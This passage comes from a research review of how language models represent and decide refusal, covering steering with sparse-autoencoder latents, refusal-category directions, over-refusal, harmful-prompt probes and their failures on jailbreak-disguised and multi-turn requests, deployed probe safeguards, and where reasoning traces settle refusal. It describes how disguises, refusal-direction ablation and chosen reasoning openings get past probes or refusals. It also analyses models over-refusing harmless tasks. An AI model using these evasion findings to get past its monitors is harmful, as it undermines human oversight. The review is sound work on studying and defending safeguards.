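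Steering with a random latent lowered the refusal rate on harmful XSTest prompts from 68.5% to 2.3%. He et al. take this as evidence that the choice of latent is critical. The choice does matter, but a neutral control should leave the refusal rate roughly unchanged. The random latent probably disrupted the model more generally, and because the study counts refusals by matching phrases, it would count garbled replies as compliance.

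In the other studies, random latents had weaker effects than the selected ones. The difference was large in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, where stronger steering did not consistently increase the effects of random latents. When Khindkar and Povarova set the 250 latents most associated with harmful requests to their usual values for such requests, Gemma 2 9B refused 8 of 50 harmless questions. Random latents set to values of matching size produced no refusals in 150 attempts. The effect is small, but random disturbance is unlikely to explain it.

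Duan asked whether researchers could predict a latent's side effects before steering with it. The study tested 300 latents from each of four models, GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, by adding their decoder directions one at a time while the models processed Wikipedia text. One measure was stability, the average cosine between the change in next-word scores in each context and the mean change over all contexts. The other was collateral spread, the number of latents in a later layer that changed noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

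There is a simple reason to expect some predictability. For a small push of size α along a decoder direction d, the change in a later latent j is approximately

Δuⱼ ≈ α gⱼ·d

where gⱼ is the gradient of that latent with respect to the activation. If d has a large projection onto the gradients of many later latents, steering will disturb them all. The gradients require extra computation, so Duan used cheaper clues, such as how close d lies to other decoder directions, which latents tend to be active together, and how d would affect next-word scores directly.

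These clues predicted side effects better than a latent's firing frequency did. The average rank correlation with the measured effects rose by 0.39 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia and 0.45 in Llama, but by only 0.19 in Gemma. Duan then used the predictions to choose new latents. In Llama, latents predicted to be clean had a collateral spread of 0.209, compared with 0.281 for those predicted to be messy, but they were not significantly more stable. In Pythia, only stability improved. The most useful clue also differed between models, so a researcher would have to refit the predictor for each model and SAE. Duan did not test refusal latents or benchmark scores, and a latent that steers cleanly on Wikipedia text could still make a chat model refuse harmless questions.

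Ding and colleagues try to reduce the side effects by suppressing latents that support the start of a harmful answer and separately strengthening latents associated with refusals. They tested this method on two small Qwen3.5 base models, using 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. They report that earlier SAE methods often had too little effect, or seemed safe only because the model's output collapsed. Their own method produced many more coherent refusals and largely preserved scores on two general benchmarks. The harmful requests were tuned to succeed against one of the two models, so the test is demanding for that model but may represent other models poorly. The results suggest that strengthening refusal does not automatically remove a model's tendency to continue with a harmful answer.

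### Eleven categories of refusal

Chat models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares eleven categories of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, using prompts from WildGuardMix (a safety dataset), SORRY-Bench, CoCoNot and XSTest. Six categories concern safety or policy, including unqualified professional advice. Four others cover requests that treat the model as a person (humanising), ask for something it can't do, such as transcribing audio (unsupported), are too ambiguous to answer (indeterminate), or leave out necessary information (incomplete).

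The paper calls the last category over-refusal, but the name is misleading. According to an appendix, the category contrasts XSTest's unsafe prompts with its safe ones, so its direction concerns harmful requests that resemble harmless ones. When the researchers compared harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused with harmless prompts it had answered, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 to the usual direction between harmful and harmless prompts.

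The researchers computed a direction for each category as the difference in means between 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. They give 0.4 to 0.6 as the typical cosine similarity between categories. In the full results for Gemma, 18 of the 55 pairs fall in that range, 26 are higher and 11 are lower. The cosines range from −0.06, between incomplete requests and XSTest, to 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes. The seven safety-related categories have an average cosine of 0.71 with each other, and the other four average 0.64. The average between the two groups is 0.42. Sampling noise cannot explain these differences, because directions computed from different prompts in the same category had average cosines above 0.95.

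The design of the study may explain some of the similarity. Ten of the eleven directions use the same pool of harmless prompts as a baseline. If the means for two categories and for the harmless prompts were orthogonal and equal in length, subtracting the harmless mean from the other two would give directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5. A value near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of a shared refusal signal.

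The source of the prompts seems to matter too. The safety direction from CoCoNot has an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with the four other CoCoNot categories, while the safety direction from WildGuardMix averages 0.24 with the same four. Both safety directions concern harmful requests, so part of the difference may come from how each dataset phrases its prompts.

Subject matter is a less likely explanation, since every category covers many subjects. The researchers also rewrote the prompts for some directions to invite a different kind of refusal on the same subject. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the steered model refused by citing its limitations in 26 of 50 cases, compared with 6 without steering. Of the other five kinds of rewriting, two had no such effect and three changed only 4 to 7 replies. The researchers conclude that the directions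 mainly track the reason for refusing. This is plausible for Gemma, but the evidence comes largely from one of the six tests.

### Adding and removing the directions

The researchers then added each direction while Gemma responded to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that it normally refused half of each group. The first two columns of numbers below show how often Gemma refused the harmless prompts with a direction added at moderate and at high strength. The next column shows the most common reason Gemma gave for refusing harmful prompts at high strength. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers removed one safety direction and gave Gemma 47 prompts per category that it had previously refused.

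| Category | Harmless refused, moderate | Harmless refused, high | Main reason given | Refusals left without safety direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, WildGuardMix | 59% | 100% | Safety | 11% |
| Safety, CoCoNot | 56% | 100% | Safety | 15% |
| Hate speech | 65% | 100% | Safety | 0% |
| Help with crimes | 66% | 100% | Safety | 0% |
| Inappropriate topics | 60% | 100% | Safety | 0% |
| Professional advice | 82% | 100% | Safety | 6% |
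| XSTest | 65% | 98% | Safety | 4% |
| Humanising | 38% | 97% | Model's limitations | 45% |
| Unsupported | 38% | 96% | Model's limitations | 45% |
| Indeterminate | 40% | 90% | Model's limitations | 45% |
| Incomplete | 38% | 88% | Unclear request | 34% |

At high strength, every direction also made Gemma refuse at least 98% of harmful prompts. The researchers conclude that all eleven give nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal, and so act as a single control. But testing a model that refuses almost everything shows little about that trade-off. At moderate strength, refusal of harmful prompts ranged from 91% to 99%, while over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82%. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the curves can still be told apart at this strength.

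The directions could still share one trade-off between refusal and over-refusal if some only needed stronger steering. We can test this by comparing settings with the same refusal rate on harmful prompts. At five settings, that rate was exactly 98%, but over-refusal ranged from 65% with the hate speech direction to 88% with the incomplete-request direction. The trade-off curves therefore seem similar but not identical, though small differences in refusal near 100% are hard to measure.

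Under weak steering, Gemma refused 89–97% of harmful prompts but only 20–29% of harmless ones, although it reportedly refused half of each without steering. Adding a refusal direction should not halve refusals of harmless prompts, so the two conditions may have differed in some other way. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests barely changed either rate, even at full strength.

The directions differ more clearly in the reasons models give for refusing. With the humanising direction, all of Gemma's refusals cited the model's nature or limitations, even though the prompts were harmful. The pattern was weaker in the other models, with 48% of Llama's replies and 64% of Qwen's giving a safety reason.

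Removing the safety direction separates the categories better than adding directions does. In Gemma, it nearly eliminated refusals in most of the safety-related categories but left 34–45% in the four non-safety categories. The paper summarises the remaining non-safety refusal rate as roughly 30–50% across the three models, but the full range is 11–49%, with incomplete requests lowest in every model. Llama still refused 43% of CoCoNot's safety prompts, so removing the direction does not always separate safety refusals from the others. The researchers chose these prompts based on Gemma's behaviour, so only Gemma's figures measure a change from a known starting point. More than half of Gemma's non-safety refusals disappeared, which suggests that they partly depend on whatever the safety direction represents.

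The researchers report that a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories suppresses refusal much more broadly, and they take this as a sign of a shared component. In their main table, this mixed direction stops 87.1% of refusals in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama and 81.1% in Gemma. In the detailed results, those figures come from other ways of choosing the prompts, and Qwen's comes from a single dataset. The simple mixture averaged 35.0%, 37.9% and 45.8%. It also used different harmless prompts from the single-category directions, so mixing categories may not be why it worked better than most of them.

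### Does a shared core explain the results?

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* attributes these findings to a core of latents common to all kinds of refusal, plus rarer latents that shape the style. On this account, each direction is a different combination of largely the same latents, so adding any of these directions activates the core latents more strongly and makes the model refuse.

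The evidence for the core is the overlap between lists of latents. For each category, the researchers ranked Gemma's 16,384 latents by the difference in firing rates and kept the top 1,000. They report that all eleven lists share 878 latents at layer 9, 893 at layer 20 and 882 at layer 31. These counts are inconsistent with their other tables. At layer 20, the lists for CoCoNot safety and XSTest share only 767 latents, so all eleven lists can share at most 767. The same reasoning limits the shared total to 787 at layer 9 and 731 at layer 31.

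An overlap of 767 would still be far above chance, since two random lists of this length would share about 61 latents. But the lists may be too long for the comparison to mean much. If only about 91 latents are active at a token, as in the SAE that Khindkar and Povarova used, a few dozen prompts might not yield 1,000 latents that fire more often on refused prompts. Latents tied at zero would fill the remaining places, and a sorting rule could easily put the same ones in every list. The shared harmless prompts would also increase the overlap. An overlap among the top 10 latents, which the researchers used for steering, would be better evidence.

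Even a real overlap in latents would not explain why different refusal directions have similar effects, because those effects also depend on how each direction weights the latents. Suppose two latents have perpendicular decoder directions, and one refusal direction combines them with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 while another uses 0.1 and 0.9. The two refusal directions use the same latents, but their cosine similarity is only 0.22. If only the first latent causes refusal, the first direction is nine times as effective as the second.

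The researchers also rebuilt each category's direction from its refusal latents. The reconstructions had average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals, so the latents capture the directions reasonably well. This does not show that the categories use the latents in the same way. The directions for incomplete requests and XSTest are so far apart that they must combine the latents very differently.

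Steering with the latents gives mixed support for the idea of a single control for refusal. Adding the average decoder direction of the top 10 latents raised both refusal and over-refusal in Gemma for every category. But steering with the latents for help with crimes made Llama refuse 98% of harmless prompts and only 59% of harmful ones. A single control for refusal should not make a model refuse harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

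The most direct test would be to set only the core latents to zero. If the account is right, refusals should then fall in all eleven categories, and removing the tail should change the style of refusals but not their number. The paper describes this kind of intervention but reports no such result for the core. Its data therefore support overlapping signals and differences in style, but the shared core remains a hypothesis. A simpler explanation for the steering results is that most of the directions point away from the same harmless prompts, and pushing the model far enough away from requests it normally answers makes it refuse.

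### Harmful requests and questions about the model

Khindkar and Povarova studied questions about the model itself, such as requests for its system prompt, which are not among the eleven categories. In Gemma 2 9B, they used a linear classifier to find one direction separating harmful requests from ordinary questions and another separating questions about the model from ordinary questions. The cosine between these directions was 0.25. The harmful-request direction had a cosine of 0.68 with the difference in means between harmful and ordinary prompts, while the direction for questions about the model had a cosine of 0.24 with it.

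These cosines are weak evidence on their own, because with only 10 prompts per category, many different directions would have separated the categories perfectly. Even the two directions for the same contrast, harmful against ordinary, had a cosine of only 0.68. Khindkar and Povarova acknowledge this and base their claims on interventions.

The researchers first removed the 250 latents most associated with each category at layer 20. Without intervention, the model refused all the harmful requests and all the questions about itself. Removing the latents for harmful requests lowered refusals of those requests to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Removing the latents for questions about the model lowered refusals of those questions to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 95%. Removing random latents made no difference, and the model kept answering ordinary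 questions throughout.

The separation is less complete than those percentages suggest, because they come from a classifier that looks for typical refusal phrases. When GPT-4o mini judged the replies to questions about the model, removing the self-reference latents reduced refusals from 65% to 40%, but deflections rose from 35% to 50% and replies that were neither rose from 0% to 10%. The model had mostly changed how it avoided the question. Its compliance changed by 0.20 on a five-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.55. The corresponding removal for harmful requests had a clearer effect of 0.85, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.50. Each test used at most 20 prompts.

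In a second experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the difference-in-means direction for harmful requests while the model answered 10 questions about itself. The model still refused more than 80% of the questions, but now said that answering could cause harm. Words and phrases about danger or prohibition rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 when random directions were added. Part of the increase comes from stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", which they included in the count. Conversely, adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests raised phrases about being a language model only from 0.2 to 2.8 per 100 tokens.

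### Is there a single control?

The selective removals are compatible with the idea that every refusal direction acts on the same control, because adding a direction and removing one test different things. Suppose the two components in the earlier example are harm, h, and questions about the model, s, and the model refuses when h + s exceeds 5. Harmful requests have (h, s) = (6, 0), questions about the model have (0, 6) and ordinary questions have (0, 0). The decision depends only on the sum, so adding 6 to either component makes the model refuse an ordinary question. But each category raises the sum through a separate component, so removing h stops refusals of harmful requests and leaves refusals of questions about the model unchanged.

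The same model can explain the change in wording. Adding 6 units of h to a question about the model gives (6, 6), which it still refuses. If later layers also use h to select the reason, the refusal will now mention harm. One number may be enough to determine whether the model refuses, but the wording depends on at least one more.

Khindkar and Povarova instead favour two separate circuits, because removing each set of latents has effects that develop differently across layers. Removing the self-reference latents had some effect at layer 9, while removing the harmful-request latents had almost none until layer 20. However, separate inputs to a shared decision could produce the same pattern. At layer 31, removing the harmful-request latents increased compliance by 0.75 points for harmful requests and 0.65 points for questions about the model. This would be expected if the signals had partly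 merged by then, but the confidence intervals are wide and the study tested only three layers.

Removing the safety direction eliminated more than half of Gemma's refusals in the four non-safety categories. This does not fit the simplest version of the model, in which each kind of refusal has a fully separate input. The inputs may overlap, or the safety direction may include part of the later signal that all the inputs feed. As with concept cones, holding a late projection fixed could distinguish these possibilities, but neither study did this.

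## Prompts that fall on the wrong side of the boundary

A chat model may refuse to explain how to kill the lights in a room, and it may answer a disguised harmful request. A probe on the model's activations can make the same two mistakes, flagging the harmless question and passing the harmful request. Sometimes this happens because the activations do not distinguish the prompt from prompts of the other kind. In other cases the activations contain the distinction, but the probe or the model's own later layers do not use it. Retraining a probe can correct its mistakes only if the activations contain the distinction.

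### Harmless tasks on alarming text

Zhao and colleagues found that Llama 2 refused some harmless requests even though their harmfulness scores were clearly low, so a model can over-refuse without mistaking the request for a harmful one. Models also over-refuse when a harmless task involves alarming text. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B five tasks: judging the sentiment of a text, translating it, rephrasing it, decoding a cipher and answering a question from a supplied passage. The texts ranged from everyday instructions to openly harmful requests. They counted any refusal of these tasks as over-refusal, whatever the text contained, although a developer might reasonably want a model to refuse to translate some dangerous texts.

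The researchers compared two directions:

harmful refusal = mean of refused harmful requests − mean of answered benign requests

over-refusal = mean of refused benign requests − mean of answered benign requests

At layer 17, the cosine between the two directions was 0.41. As with the eleven refusal categories, a shared baseline alone could give a value near 0.5, so 0.41 suggests that the directions have little else in common. But the figure depends heavily on the prompts and the model. When the researchers extended the study to twelve tasks and 3,725 prompts, the cosine was 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma 3 4B.

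The over-refusal direction varies by task because activations in the middle layers group mainly by task. At layer 12, the silhouette score for separating the five tasks was 0.45. Within a task, the score for separating refused from answered prompts peaked at only 0.17, in a later layer. An over-refused translation therefore lies close to the translations the model answered. The refusal rate also varies by task. In the larger study, Llama refused 36.7% of benign translation requests and 27.7% of benign sentiment requests, but only 1.6% of requests to label parts of speech.

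The researchers ran principal component analysis on the activations of each group of refused prompts to compare how many dimensions the groups span. Over-refusals needed more components than harmful refusals to account for 80% of the variance. Sample size does not explain this, because there were only 48 over-refusals, against 75 harmful refusals, and a smaller sample would tend to need fewer components. But activations also vary with subject and wording, so the over-refused prompts may simply have been more diverse.

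A narrower measure is the share of a set of per-task directions that the single best direction captures. In Llama, this share was 79.7% for harmful refusal and 46.9% for over-refusal. The gap was far smaller in Qwen2.5 7B (78.9% and 74.6%) and Gemma 3 4B (73.5% and 67.3%). Several tasks produced fewer than 20 over-refusals in Llama, and the noise in directions from so few prompts would also lower the share. The evidence that over-refusal needs more directions than harmful refusal is reasonable for Llama and weak for the other two models.

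Maskey and colleagues also trained probes at every layer. One identified the task with 80% accuracy at the first layer and 99% by layer 6, as expected, since each task has its own fixed instruction. A second, which distinguished over-refused prompts from answered ones, improved more gradually and peaked in the middle layers. All 48 over-refusals came from translation and sentiment analysis, while more than half of the answered prompts came from other tasks, so this probe could have sorted many prompts by task alone. A third probe separated over-refusals from harmful refusals almost perfectly from the first layer, but Maskey and colleagues warn that it may have detected differences in vocabulary between the source datasets.

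Interventions give better evidence that the two kinds of refusal differ. Removing the harmful-refusal direction lowered over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but it lowered refusal of harmful requests even further, from 65% to 20%. A method that steers differently for each task did better, eliminating over-refusal and leaving refusal of harmful requests at 30%, though that is still less than half the original rate. No single attention head seemed to control over-refusal. Replacing one head's output with its output on an answered prompt reversed at most 3 of 49 over-refusals.

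### Requests from distressed users

Wording unrelated to the task can also push a harmless request towards refusal. Miao and colleagues placed either a calm or a distressed first-person sentence before each of 512 otherwise unchanged requests, half of them harmful. A human evaluator and GPT-4o rated the distressed versions 2.73 points higher for distress on a five-point scale. In a sample of 64 pairs, they found no case where the added sentence changed the request's aim or whether it was harmful.

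The researchers measured the projection onto their refusal direction at the last input token, in units of its standard deviation across the calm requests. Distress moved benign requests towards refusal on average in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but it did not move harmful requests consistently. The effect also appeared in the probabilities of the model's first word. The total probability of a set of refusing words, divided by that of a set of complying words, rose by a factor of about 2.1 in Llama and 25 in Qwen.

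To correct the shift, the researchers selected the 32 sparse autoencoder latents whose decoder directions best matched the refusal direction. They averaged the change in those latents between the calm and distressed versions, converted it into a vector, and subtracted that vector at one layer. The table shows how often each model refused benign requests.

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
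| Calm sentence | 17.2% | 6.3% |
| Distressed sentence | 21.4% | 22.9% |
| Distressed, correction at its estimated size | 18.8% | 18.0% |
| Distressed, random vector of the same length | 19.5% | 21.1% |
| Distressed, amplified correction | 7.3% | 7.3% |

In Llama, the correction at its estimated size did better than the random vector by only one or two prompts out of 128. One reason is that the chosen latents carry only 30.2% of the shift along the refusal direction in Llama, and 59.0% in Qwen.

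The headline result of 7.3% comes from multiplying the correction by 20 in Llama and 10 in Qwen. In Llama, this left refusals far below the 17.2% for calm requests, so the amplified vector must be reducing refusal in general as well as cancelling the effect of distress. Miao and colleagues also caution against reading it as an exact cancellation. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at zero in Llama but rose from 0.5% to 2.1% in Qwen. Qwen's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65.0% to 61.5%.

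Qwen's refusals may have increased less than the table suggests. The rates for distressed requests imply 27 refusals among the 128, but when the researchers annotated the replies separately, they found only 18 that failed to answer, including those that offered only sympathy. After the amplified correction, the number of real answers rose from 98 to 112 in Llama and from 110 to 119 in Qwen.

### What a final-token probe misses

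Many probes read only the last token of the prompt. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tests how well this works when other text surrounds a harmful request. Doda trained probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on safe prompts from XSTest and on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, both in plain form and inside jailbreak templates.

| Model | Plain harmful, final token | Disguised, final token | XSTest flagged, final token | Disguised, whole sequence | XSTest flagged, whole sequence |
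|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 23.0% | 98.1% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 32.5% | 97.0% | 15.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 36.0% | 97.0% | 6.0% |

The final-token probes missed 13% to 36% of the disguised requests and flagged up to 36% of the safe XSTest prompts. Lowering the threshold would have caught more disguised requests, but it would also have flagged more safe prompts.

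These probes first compress an activation to 64 numbers, so they cannot detect any change perpendicular to the 64 directions that produce those numbers. Those directions capture 9–13% of the squared length of the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts, but only 2–4% for the difference between missed disguised prompts and harmless prompts. For a random direction in Llama's 4,096 dimensions, they would capture 1.6% on average. Using more numbers did not reliably help. Going from 64 to 1,024 raised detection from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo. The probes seem to be limited by what they learned to detect from their training prompts.

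Doda next applied the same probes to earlier tokens. The original request appeared word for word in 87 of Llama's missed prompts, 65 of Mistral's and 127 of OLMo's, or between 35% and 55% of each model's misses. In all of these prompts, the probe's score rose above the threshold within the request and fell below it by the final token. Llama's average peak score within the request was 0.998, and its average score at the final token was 0.174.

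A high score at an earlier token is, by itself, very weak evidence that the probe detected the harm before its score fell, because safe prompts produce similar peaks. Taking the highest score over all tokens flagged every disguised prompt, but it also flagged every XSTest prompt. In Llama, the average peak on XSTest was 0.998 as well.

The whole-sequence results in the table come from a method that considers how activations develop through the user's text. Doda reduced each token's activation to 64 principal components and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful prompts and one to harmless ones. Such a model treats a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states, here two, each of which tends to produce its own range of activations. For a prompt whose activations are z₁ to z_T, the score is

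s = (1 / T) · [log p_harm(z₁…z_T) − log p_harmless(z₁…z_T)]

This method caught 236 of the 250 disguised requests that the final-token probe had missed in Llama, 106 of 118 in Mistral and 310 of 328 in OLMo. It also flagged fewer safe prompts. Doda set its threshold using only plain prompts, not disguised ones.

The recovery is hard to interpret because Doda did not test harmless requests inside the same templates. The method may partly respond to the templates instead of the harmful requests inside them. Prompt length could contribute too, since its rank correlation with the score on XSTest was 0.30 to 0.48. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic, not a detector ready for use.

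### Harm that emerges over a conversation

In a long conversation, the harmful aim may not be apparent in any single message. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* examined three automated attack methods that use up to ten turns, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The researchers computed harmfulness directions from 100 topic-matched pairs of harmful and harmless goals, then tested them on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another dataset, chosen to be unlike the first.

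Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate as they went on. The best direction came from the last turn of complete conversations, and its AUROC was highest in the middle to late layers. A direction computed from goals stated in a single message was less consistent. Dropping the earlier messages or merging the whole conversation into one message generally lowered AUROC. A monitor that reads each new message on its own would therefore lose some of the signal.

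The researchers conclude that these attacks do not succeed by hiding harm from the model. They add that the AUROC may rise simply because later messages state the harmful aim more openly. The style of an attack may also raise the AUROC, because the harmful conversations were attacks and the harmless ones were ordinary dialogues. Directions from the three attack methods had low to moderate cosines with each other, and each generally worked best on its own method, as we would expect if they partly captured style.

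Signals related to refusal were less separable and only weakly aligned with harmfulness. However, the "refusal" direction in this study comes from comparing successful attacks with failed ones, and a failed attack may end in a vague answer instead of a refusal. All the conversations compared also have harmful aims, so telling them apart is harder than telling harmful goals from harmless ones. The study ran no interventions, so it cannot show whether a weak refusal signal lets the attacks succeed.

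The researchers cite earlier work on one model that seems to show the opposite. In that work, the activations for the model's final reply moved towards the region of harmless text as the conversation got longer. The new study used activations from the user's messages instead, so both results can hold if a model represents the aim of those messages as harmful but its own reply as harmless.

### Surface patterns and new sources

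In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues attribute their probes' failures on unfamiliar datasets to surface patterns, but a badly placed threshold could also be responsible. If only the threshold were wrong, the probes should still have flagged a larger share of harmful prompts than of harmless ones. But in 9 of 14 combinations of model and training set, they flagged a larger share of Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions and questions, than of the harmful prompts in HarmBench.

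In Gemma 3 27B, for example, a probe trained on harmful prompts from ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10.2% of the harmless prompts in Dolly and none of the harmful ones in HarmBench. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca and were mostly instructions, so the probe may have learned partly to flag questions. Other probes also had flawed directions, flagging 40–80% of XSTest's safe prompts. As in Noël's test, a simple text-only classifier also did well on familiar sources, usually with over 95% accuracy.

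Wang and colleagues then asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe. The models correctly classified at least 99.8% of the ordinary prompts and 96.5% to 99.8% of the harmful ones, including the HarmBench prompts on which the probes had failed. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use that understanding. The first claim is well supported for openly harmful prompts, though they report no such test on XSTest or on their edited prompts. The second is less certain, because asking about safety may cause a model to compute a judgement that it would not otherwise make, so the judgement may be absent at the last token when the model receives only the request.

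### Probes in deployed systems

Despite these failures, two laboratories have built probes into safeguards for their own models. Both trained the probes on more varied data and changed how they combine scores across tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes, designed to detect requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These requests are difficult to detect because defenders and attackers often ask similar questions.

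The main problem for Kramár and colleagues was that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. Averaging the token scores can hide a short harmful passage. If each token in a 100-token passage scores 5 and the rest of a 10,000-token prompt scores −1 per token, the average is −0.94, and a threshold of zero lets the prompt through. Kramár and colleagues therefore used learned weights to average the scores within each window of ten consecutive tokens, then took the highest average, which would be 5 in this example. A small neural network processed each token's activation before this step.

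Taking a maximum had failed completely in Doda's experiment. The difference probably comes from training. Doda's probes were trained only on final tokens, so they hadn't learned to give low scores in the middle of a harmless prompt. DeepMind's probes were trained with scores pooled over whole prompts, on data that included benign prompts resembling attacks.

Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on data that differed from the training data, including long documents, conversations and jailbreaks. They measured a weighted sum of misses and false alarms, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro did when prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They also combined the two methods, using the probe's result when its score was very low or very high and sending the cases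 in between to the language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, although the error bars were wide.

DeepMind has deployed such probes in Gemini. In tests, the new probe designs solved much of the long-prompt problem, but jailbreaks and long conversations remained difficult. The new designs did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted their prompts to the defence.

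Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its linear probe monitors the reply as the model writes it, as well as the prompt. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so the probe has to learn which tokens matter. For this, the researchers averaged its score over the last M tokens:

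z̄ₜ = (1 / M) · Σₖ (w·xₜ₋ₖ + b), with k from 0 to M − 1

With M = 10, one token that scores 8 among nine that score −2 gives an average of −1, so a single odd word does not trigger an alarm, but ten tokens that score 1 each do. The training loss also gave more weight to the tokens that mattered most for the classification, so that the probe could treat the harmless opening of an exchange as harmless.

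The probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe and classifier detect partly different signals, so they work better together than either does alone. In a test on real traffic, with blocking turned off, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. A 0.05% rate means about 50 flags per 100,000 exchanges, compared with about 1,000 at a 1% false-alarm rate. The system also used less than a fortieth of the computation needed to check every exchange with a single large classifier.

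A low flag rate does not measure how many harmful requests get through. To test this, Anthropic had people spend more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system. None found a method that obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is much better evidence of robustness than a score on a fixed dataset, but the test covered the full system, so it does not show how well the linear probe would have resisted these attacks by itself.

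### Representation or readout

Probes fail on unfamiliar datasets mainly because of how they read the model's activations. Wang and colleagues' probes rated some harmless sources as more dangerous than HarmBench, even though the models themselves could classify HarmBench prompts as harmful. The failures on long prompts in Gemini seem to have the same cause, since pooling the same activations differently largely fixed them.

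Activations from the whole prompt allowed much better detection of Doda's disguised requests, so reading only the final token was at least part of the problem. The final token's activation may still have contained the harm signal, because a linear probe finds only what Barez and colleagues call linearly accessible information. To find out, an experimenter could train linear and nonlinear probes on some disguised prompts, along with harmless requests in the same disguises, and test them on new disguises. Success would show that the original readout was at fault, but failure could mean either that the signal was absent or that it was just hard to learn.

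The emotional shift is a change in the representation, because the activations move towards refusal while the request stays the same. Miao and colleagues did not measure whether the model also came to represent the request as more harmful. For ordinary over-refusal, Zhao and colleagues found low harmfulness scores, which suggests that the model sometimes represents the request correctly but its later layers still produce a refusal. Maskey and colleagues' results cannot settle this, because their directions distinguish refused prompts from answered ones and do not measure harmfulness separately.

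Harmful requests disguised as computer code are the best candidate for missing information, because they barely activated the harmfulness direction in Chua and colleagues' tests. The early turns of a multi-turn attack are a different case, since the text may contain nothing harmful for the model to represent if the user has not yet revealed a harmful aim.

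## How reasoning, persona and answer format affect refusal

Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from activations at the template tokens just before the reply, where an ordinary chat model has to select its first words. These activations also depend on the rest of the context, such as a system prompt or an instruction about answer format. A reasoning model writes a long text between the request and the reply, so it may determine whether to refuse well after the point where researchers usually measure.

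### When a reasoning model settles on refusing

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, before they reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four such open models. Two are distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training Llama 3.1 8B and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the output of its much larger R1. The other two are Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They sampled five traces for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, then five replies from each trace. An automatic judge scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

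Replies from the same reasoning trace varied less than replies from different traces, which suggests that the models had not already decided whether to refuse before reasoning. Fixing the trace lowered the average standard deviation of the scores from 0.212 to 0.108 in the distilled Llama, from 0.230 to 0.118 in the distilled Qwen, from 0.105 to 0.065 in Qwen3 and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS.

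Some of this reduction comes from sample size. The standard deviation for a fixed trace uses five replies, while the one for a prompt uses up to 25, and a small sample often contains no example of a rare outcome. If every reply had an independent 10% chance of complying, whatever the trace, we would expect the standard deviation to fall from about 0.28 for a prompt to about 0.17 for a fixed trace. The averages for Qwen3 fall by the same proportion, so they are weak evidence. The fall in GPT-OSS is far too large for sample size to explain.

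Individual prompts give stronger evidence. For one request, two of the distilled Llama's five traces always led to full compliance, and the other three always led to refusal. If each answer were an independent coin toss, this split would occur less than once in a million prompts. Prompts that a model always refuses don't show whether it decided before the trace or reached the same conclusion in every trace.

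Yamaguchi and colleagues also examined where in the trace the outcome forms. For each of two models, the distilled Llama and GPT-OSS, they selected 32 prompts on which the trace largely determined the outcome. They cut each trace after successive sentences and had the model write ten new endings from each cut. The first sentence often fixed the outcome in the distilled Llama, while the outcome settled more gradually in GPT-OSS. They suggest that distillation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its function, though the two models also differ in size.

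The wording of the first sentence strongly affected compliance. The researchers tried 29 opening sentences in the distilled Llama, spread over six harmful requests. The nine that described a user or another person as asking for something all had average compliance scores of 0.07 or less. Many of those that went straight to the task led to compliance, with scores of up to 0.99. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in the Qwen model, which was distilled from the same teacher model. For a given request, the activations at the end of the prompt are identical whichever opening sentence follows, so no direction measured there could have predicted which runs would end in refusal.

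### Directions from the prompt and from the reasoning

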